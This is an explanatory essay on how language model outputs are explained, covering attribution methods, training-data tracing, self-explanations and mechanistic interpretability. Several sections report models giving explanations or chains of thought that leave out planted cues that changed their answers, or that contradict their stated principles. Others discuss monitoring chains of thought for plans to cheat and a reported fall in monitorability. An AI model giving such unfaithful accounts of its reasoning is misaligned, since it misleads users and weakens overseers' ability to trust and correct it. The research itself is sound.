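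For the same letters, leave-one-out gives phrase A 0.6 and phrase B 0.5, which add up to more than the total. LIME gives 0.4 and 0.3 if it weights every version of the prompt equally, but its results move towards 0.6 and 0.5 if it gives little weight to the version with neither phrase. All of these results are calculated correctly from the same measurements. They differ because there is no single correct way to measure a phrase's contribution when its effect depends on the other phrase.

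### SMILE for text and images

SMILE is a variant of LIME that compares outputs statistically. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts it to language models and to image editors that follow written instructions. The adapted method removes words from the instruction, runs the model on each shortened version and measures how far the result is from the original using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another. For text, the distributions consist of words positioned by meaning, so replacing "doctor" with "physician" adds little to the distance. For images, the method compares numerical encodings that reflect what an image shows more than its individual pixels. A weighted regression then gives each word in the instruction a score.

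One of Dehghani's instructions was "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The shortened versions that produced snowy scenes were the ones that kept "snowing", so this word received by far the highest score. The explanation is believable and easy to check, but few users would have needed it.

The results for text are weaker. With the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" and 32 altered copies, the weighted sum accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the outputs of each of three language models. With 256 copies it accounted for only 24 to 43 per cent. Removing words from a six-word prompt can produce only 64 different versions, so the 256 copies must include repeats. The good fit at 32 may be partly due to the small sample. At 256, more than half of the variation came from things that a sum of separate word effects can't represent, such as the joint effects of words and random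 sampling.

Dehghani also added three asterisks to the end of ten prompts, which ought to make no difference, and compared the scores before and after. The overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (0 for sets with nothing in common, 1 for identical sets), averaged 0.62 for OpenAI's model and about 0.45 for the other two. In a similar test with image editors it was 0.85. The low figures may mean that the explanation method is unstable or that asterisks do affect the language models, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Explaining one edit with 60 altered instructions took about 20 minutes on two of the three image editors, which is too slow for routine use.

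To test accuracy, Dehghani marked the words in each prompt that should matter and checked whether the method scored them higher than the others. The method did this fairly well on the language models. But if a model had relied on an unexpected word, an explanation that showed this would have been rated less accurate.

### Faithful or merely plausible

In 2020, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished between an explanation's faithfulness, the extent to which it reflects the model's actual reasoning, and its plausibility, the extent to which it convinces people. Dehghani's keyword test measures something close to plausibility. So did a survey in which Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed highlighted texts to 88 machine-learning practitioners. Significantly more of them thought that scores based on text similarity explained the model better than scores based on its own probabilities, although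 the automated tests hadn't shown this advantage. As the researchers acknowledge, the survey recorded perceptions of faithfulness, and the practitioners could not see what the model had relied on.

Researchers usually test faithfulness with more deletions. If the explanation is right, removing the high-scoring parts should change the output greatly, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. Language models complicate this test because they can fall back on what they learned in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that they can still write plausible text without the sentences that supposedly mattered. For instance, a model summarising an article about Marie Curie may have used the sentence that gives her birthplace, even though it could probably have supplied that fact from its training.

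Deletion also creates prompts that nobody would write. One of the shortened instructions in the snow example was "Transform the to it". A model's response to this may reveal little about how it handles ordinary English. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds the objection into a stricter definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone makes a specified kind of change to the input.
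- **Validity:** the model must have met that kind of change in training.

Ordinary deletion methods fail this definition's validity condition. Gradient methods, which calculate how the output would respond to minute changes in the numbers representing each token, fail the agreement condition, because these responses are a poor guide to what happens when a whole word is removed. The paper aims to train models that satisfy both conditions, which is a reason for using a strict definition, though few existing chatbots would meet it. The definition still helps make a user's question precise, because applying it requires specifying which changes the explanation should predict.

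### What the failures of older methods mean for generative models

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a simple test of the saliency maps used to explain image classifiers. They replaced a classifier's trained parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time. If a map shows what the network has learned, this should change the map beyond recognition. Some methods passed, but others still produced nearly the same map because they were mostly picking out edges in the picture. People had found these maps convincing, so they are another example of plausible explanations that were not faithful to the model.

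The conclusions about particular methods apply to image classifiers and can't simply be transferred to chatbots, but the reasoning behind the check and the dispute it was part of are relevant to both. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that debates over whether a language model's attention explains its output echo earlier debates about saliency maps.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) applied a related check to language models. It tested eight attribution methods on versions of Llama and Mistral, in classification and open-ended writing, and included a control that scored words at random. An established test of faithfulness favoured any method that gave generally high scores, because the test then deleted fewer words. On film reviews, the test kept about 80 words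 for the random control and about 20 for several gradient methods, and the control got a better result than those methods.

Huang and Chan corrected for this by making every method keep the same expected number of words. No method was clearly best when they tested whether the high-scoring words preserved the output. Their own new method had the highest average for both models when they tested whether removing those words changed the output. For one model, however, it averaged 0.520 against 0.499 for random scoring, and three well-known methods did no better than random. For the other model, a different three fell below random. Since Huang and Chan designed both the test and the winning method, others need to repeat the comparison. The older methods' poor results are harder to attribute to self-interest, and they mean that a user can't assume a heatmap from a standard tool is better than chance.

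In one of their examples, a model correctly classified a film review containing the phrase "very little positive" as negative. Several methods highlighted words such as "positive" individually, which could mislead users by missing the phrase that reversed their meaning. The effect came from the words in combination, as it did with the two phrases in the letter.

Each part of a generated answer depends on the parts before it, which also creates a source of error that classification lacks. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) accounts for this by building a graph of influences among the prompt and the successive parts of the answer. On 500 examples, the graph version did better than the plain version in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average and 30 per cent at most. The methods can evidently be improved, but explanations that start out poor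 may still be poor after a modest gain.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a mathematical limit on methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. Complete means that the scores add up to the total change in the output, and linear means that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. For any moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. In the letter example, the values 0.4 and 0.3 fit two situations in which deleting B has different effects, so nobody can work out the effect from the values.

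The theorem applies beyond classifiers, including to a language model once a scalarizer has turned its output into a number. It shows that the problem can occur, but doesn't establish how often it does with ordinary prompts. It also doesn't directly cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the total. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate scores fail even for very simple functions if a single group of inputs is correlated, and recommends scoring groups instead. In the letter, a group score would be less detailed but would correctly credit the 0.7 to A and B jointly.

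*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The paper works out this result for collections of decision trees and a form of linear regression. The words in a prompt also carry a lot of overlapping information, so a similar result may well hold for language models, but it would have to be shown separately.

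Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and users have no agreed way to choose between them. The letter suggests that some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things. Disagreement is a concern when it comes from noise or from a method that does no better than chance. Users can't distinguish harmless disagreement from the concerning kind just by looking at two heatmaps.

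### Tracing an output to the training data

None of these methods can find the source of a fact that isn't in the prompt. If the chatbot learned from medical texts that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, the source is in its training data.

The most direct approach is to search the training data for the answer's wording. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data, keeps the longer and more unusual ones, and displays the documents that contain them. For most commercial models, only the company that holds the training data could offer such a search.

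A match proves that the wording was in the training data. If the match runs to 60 unusual words, it is strong evidence that the model has memorised the passage or a copy of it. A short match is only weak evidence of cause. "Talk to your pharmacist before taking" must occur on thousands of pages, and the model could have produced it without any particular one of them. The search can also miss causes, since a model may learn a fact from a page and state it in other words. A match doesn't show that the statement is true either, but a list of documents beside an answer looks like a list of references and may affect how much people trust it.

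Influence estimates address cause more directly. They ask how the probability of the answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. For a document *d*, the standard formula is

influence(*d*) ≈ −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*d*)

Here *f* is the log probability of the answer and *L*(*d*) is the model's error on the document. The last factor gives the direction in which training on the document would move the model's parameters, *H*⁻¹ determines how far they would move given all the other data, and ∇*f* measures how much the answer's probability would change as they move. *H* is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to use approximations.

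A training document can influence an answer without sharing any wording with it. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2023 that a training text's influence fell almost to nothing when they reversed the order of its key phrases, even though its facts stayed the same. A search for matching words couldn't reveal this drop in influence.

The estimates are imperfect evidence that a document caused an output. For large networks, they describe the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model more accurately than the effect of training it from the beginning without the document. Retraining the model without the document tests that effect directly. In one retraining approach, known as datamodels, researchers train many models on random selections of the data and fit a weighted sum to the results, as LIME does with words. This is too expensive to do with the largest language models.

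Redundant training documents cause the same problem as redundant text in a prompt. If 10,000 pages warn against combining ibuprofen with blood pressure drugs, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page's influence is close to zero even though together they are the reason for the warning. A user who sees the five most influential documents may conclude that the answer came only from those five.

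### What a user learns, and how far it applies

A good input attribution shows that certain words in the prompt affected this answer, by one measure and compared with a prompt that lacks them. This can be useful whether or not it is enough for understanding. It may show that half of an instruction had no effect on an edited image, or that a chatbot's tone depends on a phrase the user never meant to emphasise.

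The scores apply only to the prompt they came from and to inputs very close to it. They may not hold for a longer prompt or a later version of the model, and they don't reliably predict what happens when several highlighted words change together. Training-data methods are similarly narrow, since their results concern a single answer. They are also less useful for getting a better answer, because users can't change the training data.

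A user with a specific question can often do without the heatmap. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once someone has specified the task, running the model repeatedly can work better than complex attribution methods. The woman wants to know whether the warning depends on her father's blood pressure tablets, so she could ask her question 20 times with "lisinopril" in it and 20 times without. If the chatbot warns against ibuprofen 19 times in the first set and 6 times in the second, mentioning lisinopril affects its advice on this question. To find out whether it also affects the advice about naproxen, she would have to run the comparison again.

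## Explanations the model gives of itself

Few users run repeated comparisons. Most ask the chatbot for its reasons, as the woman did. Its reply, that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, is a self-explanation, a model's statement in words of why it gave its answer. Self-explanations take almost no effort to get, can cover a whole answer and allow follow-up questions. Users of commercial chatbots rarely have access to any other kind.

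### How a model comes to give reasons

MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, had a list of rules, and its programmers designed it to answer a doctor's "why?" by displaying the ones it was applying. Barez and colleagues see language models that explain themselves as a continuation of such systems, although a language model has no such list to display.

The chatbot generates its reasons token by token, just as it generated its advice. It would have done the same if the woman had pasted in another chatbot's advice and asked it to explain the reasons for that advice. Training has pushed the model towards explanations that resemble the ones people write and that raters find helpful, but ordinary training doesn't compare the stated reasons with the activations behind the original answer.

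The model may still be able to draw on its earlier computation when it replies, because attention gives it access to activations at every earlier token, including those where it produced its advice. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees the model uses them. It could construct a plausible explanation from the question and the answer alone.

A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking, routinely generate one. Because the chain comes first, it can help cause the answer, which an explanation written afterwards can't do. If the model has written that lisinopril and ibuprofen both affect the kidneys, those words are part of the input it uses to compute its advice.

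The chain is still not a record of that computation, because each of its words comes out of dozens of layers of arithmetic that it doesn't describe. The activations may favour one answer before the chain begins, and a phrase in the prompt can influence the final answer directly without appearing in the chain.

### Causes that explanations leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts to push models towards a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought generally gave other reasons and didn't mention the cue. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes the models as interpreting the evidence selectively to reach a conclusion that seemed fixed in advance.

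*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers planted hints in the prompts of reasoning models, the models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their chains of thought. It also describes psychological experiments from the 1970s in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

Eftekharizadeh's recent experiment tested explanations that models gave after answering. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions came with a sentence saying that an expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. The sentence raised the rate at which three open models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models had to explain their choice, they attributed it to the expert in 1.8, 0.4 and 6.4 per cent of cases. The models were small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and their explanations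 stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. Even so, the gap between how often the sentence changed the models' answers and how often they mentioned the expert is very large. The chatbot could well have given the same reply about blood pressure and kidneys if a hidden instruction had caused its caution about ibuprofen.

Developers read chains of thought, usually with the help of other models, to look for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is the degree to which this works. It doesn't depend on the chain being a complete explanation, since a chain that omits many influences may still contain a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring these chains can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, then the company's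 newest model, reported in September that monitorability had fallen compared with the previous model.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

Tests with planted cues work only on models that follow the cues, and newer models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes counting an explanation as faithful if reading it helps someone predict the model's answers to similar questions, a measure that doesn't depend on catching a failure.

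In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then reads about another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It predicts the first model's answer for this patient twice, once knowing only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. Finally, the first model answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right. The measure is

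normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33, which means they have reduced the number of wrong predictions by a third. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions worse.

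Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about road accidents. Every question had two possible answers.

Both questions in a pair came from real data where possible, because invented cases can be medically inconsistent. The questions also had to be close enough that an explanation of the answer to one could help predict the answer to the other. A model's explanation might be that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. This doesn't help predict whether the model's answer will be that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, because that depends on the weight it assigns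 to the bill.

Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent averaged over five predictor models. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without the explanations and about 82 per cent with them, a gain of 35 per cent when measured as the share of errors removed. Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only some of the remaining errors. Qwen3-32B was consistent enough to allow a gain of up to 78 per cent, but the gain from its explanations was 36 per cent.

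The researchers could extract complete chains of thought from the Qwen 3 models, but these helped the predictors less than the explanations in the answers did. The chains were about five times as long, and the models had not written them specifically to identify the important factors. Users who can't see a model's chain of thought may therefore be missing less than they think, at least for questions like these.

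### What the gains depend on

The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. The three weaker predictors were right 65 to 68 per cent of the time without explanations, and the explanations removed about a third of their errors. The two stronger ones started at 78 and 79 per cent, and explanations removed less than a quarter of their errors. Without explanations, all five predicted too often that the model would change its answer. Explanations corrected some of this bias, so part of the gain may come from learning that the model was likely to keep its answer.

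Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and found a different weakness. Their predictors had to guess a classifier's labels for texts chosen so that the classifier got half of them wrong. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore have scored 0.5. Yet predictors that saw only the task and the category names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, evidently because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their predictions only slightly.

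Mayne and colleagues subtract the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations, so errors that a predictor shares with the model it is predicting don't inflate the gain. But good explanations can look useless if the predictor makes little use of them. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which also uses the gain measure, tries to prevent this by telling the predictor to predict the other model's behaviour instead of answering the question itself. In tests by Poché and colleagues, a similar instruction generally lowered the scores.

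All of these predictors were language models, and a person might learn more or less from the same text. The questions were also simpler than most of what people ask chatbots. Mayne and colleagues say that extending the measure from two-way choices to free text is still an open problem. With free text, a single prediction about the chatbot's reply on ibuprofen would have to cover the warning, the suggestion of paracetamol and the advice to see a pharmacist.

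### Explanations that mislead

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations met this definition, depending on the model, and the smallest open models had the highest rates. These may include cases where the predictors would have been wrong anyway, but some of the explanations plainly contradicted what the model did next.

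In one of the moral dilemmas, a car could continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, the model chose to swerve and kill the men, which contradicted its stated principle. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Because the stated principle was clear and respectable, it was more misleading than a vague answer would have been.

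Explanations were least useful for the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the diabetes questions. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was minus 30 per cent, meaning that predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

The other datasets offer little support for the idea that models conceal their biases. On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. Mayne and colleagues think that most failures occur because the relevant reasoning is hard to put into words. But their tests gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so the results don't show what would happen if models had such an incentive.

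### Model size and counterfactual explanations

The gains show no simple relationship with model size. They rise steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models, but in the Gemma 3 family the second-smallest model has the largest gain. The commercial models show no clear trend, and their tiers are only a rough guide to their size. The figures below come from Mayne and colleagues.

| Model family | Normalised gain (%), from the smallest model or lowest tier to the highest |
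|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 to 32 billion parameters | 11, 16, 24, 29, 34, 36 |
| Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion parameters | 18, 37, 34, 35 |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 | 33, 34, 35 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 27, 34, 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | 31, 28 |

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, September 2026) found a much stronger effect of model size. A counterfactual self-explanation is a model's own account of what would have to be different for it to give another answer. For example, the researchers had a model classify a film review and then edit the review as little as possible so that its classification would change. They then gave the edited review back to the same model to see whether the classification did change. They measured faithfulness as the share of edits that succeeded.

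One study tested ten open models, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences whose logical relationship the model had to judge. The faithfulness of their explanations rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Going from 1 to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add more than 70 points at this rate. Since the measure stops at 100 per cent, the trend can't continue for long in larger models.

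The two studies measure different abilities. Kalyvas and colleagues asked whether a model can make a change that alters its answer, while Mayne and colleagues asked whether others can learn from its explanation which changes will do so. A capable model can turn a hostile review into a friendly one, and nearly any competent classifier will then label it differently. A high score on the first test may therefore reflect skill at editing and classifying as well as self-knowledge. It also doesn't show whether someone who reads the edit could predict the model's response to a different one. The results broadly agree for small open models. They disagree mainly about larger ones, and Kalyvas and colleagues didn't test any commercial models.

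They also compared ways of asking the model for an explanation. When the model first had to name the main reasons for its classification and then edit the text accordingly, its edits stayed closer to the original wording and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as evidence. But these edits changed the model's answer less often. Asking for reasons first therefore made the explanations look better to a human reader but made them less faithful.

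This kind of explanation has a practical advantage for users, because they can test it immediately. The woman could ask the chatbot for the smallest change to her question that would make it approve of ibuprofen. If it says that her father would have to stop taking lisinopril, she can remove the drug from her question and ask again in a new conversation. (The test concerns the chatbot, of course, and he should keep taking his tablets.)

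### The dispute over privileged access

A model might be able to explain its answers better than an outsider can because it has information that the outsider lacks. The privileged access hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues call it, holds that a suitably prompted model can draw on internal variables and steps that nobody could reliably recover from its behaviour alone. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can recognise in herself without observing her own behaviour.

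Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The replacements were less useful in all five families, even when they came from a stronger model. The gain from the explanations fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers infer that models do have such access.

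Self-explanations have a consistent but small advantage over explanations written by an outside model that saw only the question and the answer. For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations produced a gain of 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for the outside model's explanations. Across the five families, the outside model's explanations provided between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation.

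In the July 2026 position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. In their view, a model produces a self-explanation by the same process as the prediction, without any information about how that process works. They also point out that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the two are hard to treat as separate.

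Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that the usual tests can settle the matter. Models answer inconsistently, and even a missing comma may change the result. As with input attribution, a model may also rely on what it learned in training when researchers remove the relevant words. These are serious objections to tests that delete or invent text, but they apply less to Mayne's study, which mostly used real records and estimated the effect of randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that study but explicitly leave simulatability out of their discussion, so they don't rebut its main result.

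The disagreement is partly about what "access" means. The learned associations that make a model give a lot of weight to a patient's age may also make it write that age matters when somebody asks about the case. Its explanation would then predict its behaviour better than an outsider's, even though it had never examined its own computation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments this way, concluding that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do because it has access to its own learned abstractions, and that this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of how it processes information. Mayne's result can be correct in this sense even if the position paper is right that models can't inspect their own workings.

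Several results that seemed to show models inspecting their own internal states have had simpler explanations. In one experiment, a model correctly reported its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model could infer the temperature just as well from the prompt and the sentence. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined tests in which models had predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels as well as the models did.

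Singh and colleagues also examined a test in which models had to detect whether researchers had altered their activations, adding trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models frequently reported alterations in these trials too, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues argue that to count as introspection in the strong sense, a report must come from a representation of the internal state and not just be caused by that state. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeded a threshold, and it might be very accurate without monitoring itself in any interesting way.

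The best evidence on the other side comes from models that researchers trained for the purpose. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for 100 fictitious characters. One character chose between washing machines that differed in price, noise and three other features. Each character had random preferences, which the training data never stated. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight the character gave to each feature.

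Early in training, the model already made good choices, but its reports of its preferences correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices implied. Later the correlation rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. The model couldn't have inferred the preferences from common sense, because they were random, or from its earlier choices, because it couldn't consult them.

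Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported accurately and one that didn't. In the accurate models, the parts of the network used for choosing and for reporting were more similar, with an average similarity of 0.34 compared with 0.08 in the others. This is evidence that the reports and the choices had a common cause inside the model. However, it applies to a narrow task, and none of the smaller Qwen models developed the ability in ordinary training. A commercial chatbot that explains its drug advice may or may not work the same way.

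### What would establish a link

Eftekharizadeh's paper proposes a standard for claims that the computation behind an explanation reuses what caused the answer. Researchers tend to support such claims by tracing most of an effect to a few parts of the network, changing the explanation by copying in activations from the moment of decision, or showing that the activations contain information about the cause. Each of these results can occur even if the explanation doesn't use the cause. The standard therefore requires a control for each one, as similar as possible to the real intervention but without the information in question, and counts as evidence only the amount by which the real result exceeds the control's.

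In the experiment with the expert's opinion, copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage shifted the start of the explanation by 0.194 on the paper's scale. Activations from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting outside activations, whatever they represented. The first shift therefore doesn't prove a link between the two stages.

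Reading the cue from the activations raised a similar problem. In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh could recover almost perfectly which option the expert had named, and editing the activations on that basis had a measurable effect. When the same procedure was trained on scrambled labels, which contained no real information about the cue, it still produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect. The standard requires this control to produce clearly less than half of the effect.

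None of the three main models met the standard. A fourth met it on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret. A failed test means only that researchers haven't established the link along the route they tested. The model might use a different route, so Eftekharizadeh doesn't conclude that explanations lack access to the cause.

To apply the same standard to the chatbot's reply about her father's kidneys, the company's engineers would have to replace the activations that represent lisinopril with those for a drug that is safe to take with ibuprofen, while keeping the advice unchanged. If the explanation then stopped mentioning the kidneys, and a similar but irrelevant replacement had much less effect, they would have evidence that the stated reason drew on the model's representation of the drug. They would still need a separate test to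 show that this representation had caused the original advice.

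## Accounts of the mechanism inside the model

Engineers can't replace the activations that represent lisinopril until they find them among thousands of numbers to which nobody assigned a meaning. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what these numbers mean and how one set of them leads to the next. It aims to produce mechanistic accounts, which describe the internal states and steps that produced an output. Researchers test these accounts by changing those states.

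Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, point out that mechanistic interpretability is usually classed as a post-hoc explanation method because researchers apply it to a finished model. The label is accurate about timing, but a mechanistic account is supposed to be tied to the model's computation, and critics say other post-hoc explanations are not.

### From neurons to features

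An account of the mechanism can start with the individual neuron, a unit that computes a single number. Some neurons have a recognisable role, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron helps to represent many concepts.

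Suppose a layer with only two neurons has to represent three concepts, A, B and C. It can give them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only B is present, at strength 2, the neurons' values are −1 and 1.73. The first neuron's value would also be −1 if only C were present at that strength, so both values are needed to distinguish B from C. A feature is a direction of this kind that corresponds to something a person can name. This method works only when few concepts are present at once. If all three are equally strong, they cancel out and both values are zero.

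A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to recover such directions. It takes in the activations *x* from one layer at one token, converts them into a much longer list *f* that consists almost entirely of zeros, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)
*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training reduces the error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. In the example, the autoencoder could multiply the readings by each of the three directions, which gives −1, 2 and −1. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. In this list, B is present at strength 2, and multiplying B's direction by 2 gives back the original readings.

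Researchers label the autoencoder's features by reading the passages in which each is most active, and they can get this wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) admit to many mistakes in labeling arithmetic features. They thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They could check an arithmetic label by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but a label like "kidneys" can't be checked this way because nobody can list every sentence about kidneys.

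### From features to a graph

An autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how that state produces the next one. Besides attention, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes every token position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that the MLP makes it hard to analyze circuits, which are sets of connected components that together carry out some task. Each feature combines a great many neurons, each with its own non-linear response, so a circuit built from autoencoder features tends to become too large to study. The researchers turned to transcoders, which imitate the MLP's computation instead of describing the state before or after it.

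Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *a*(*k*) is the list of feature strengths at layer *k*, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer *ℓ* is

*ŷ*(*ℓ*) = Σ *W*(*k*→*ℓ*) *a*(*k*), summed over all layers *k* up to *ℓ*

The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, 235 of them were active at any given token, or about one in 128,000.

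Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model, which computes with features that people can label. On its own, it only roughly approximates the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of cases, on a set of prompts from which the researchers had removed the easiest. They therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. It copies the attention patterns from the original model's run and corrects the transcoder's errors at every layer and token.

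The attribution graph maps one run of this local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The strength of the link from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a weight, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming links. For example, if a "say Austin" feature receives 2.0 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital", 0.2 directly from "Dallas" and −0.4 from an error node, its total input is 3.0, and "Texas" is the main reason it is active.

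Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Software prunes the graph by removing nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group related features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes software that does the grouping.

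| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one layer and token | A short list of active features |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Activations at every layer | Features that together imitate the MLPs |
| Local replacement model | One prompt, the transcoder and its errors, the original attention patterns | The original output, computed mostly from features |
| Attribution graph | One run of the local model and one output token | Features, linked by their influence on one another |
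| Pruning and grouping | The full graph | A diagram of a few labelled groups |
| Intervention | A prediction from the diagram | A change in the original model that confirms or contradicts it |

### What the replacement model assumes

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly on the one prompt it is built for, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, error nodes add back whatever the transcoder misses. The match would be exact however much the transcoder missed, so it doesn't show how well the transcoder captures the original model's computation.

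A graph is informative about the original model only if the replacement model reaches the output by similar steps, a property Ameisen and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness. They tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the effects pointed in similar directions, scoring about 0.8 out of a possible 1, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Claims about neighbouring steps are therefore safer than claims about long chains of steps.

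The cross-layer design can itself make the graph differ from how the original model works. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed seven Copenhagen features activating one another in turn. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can't show that some of the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature that in turn reinforced them. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

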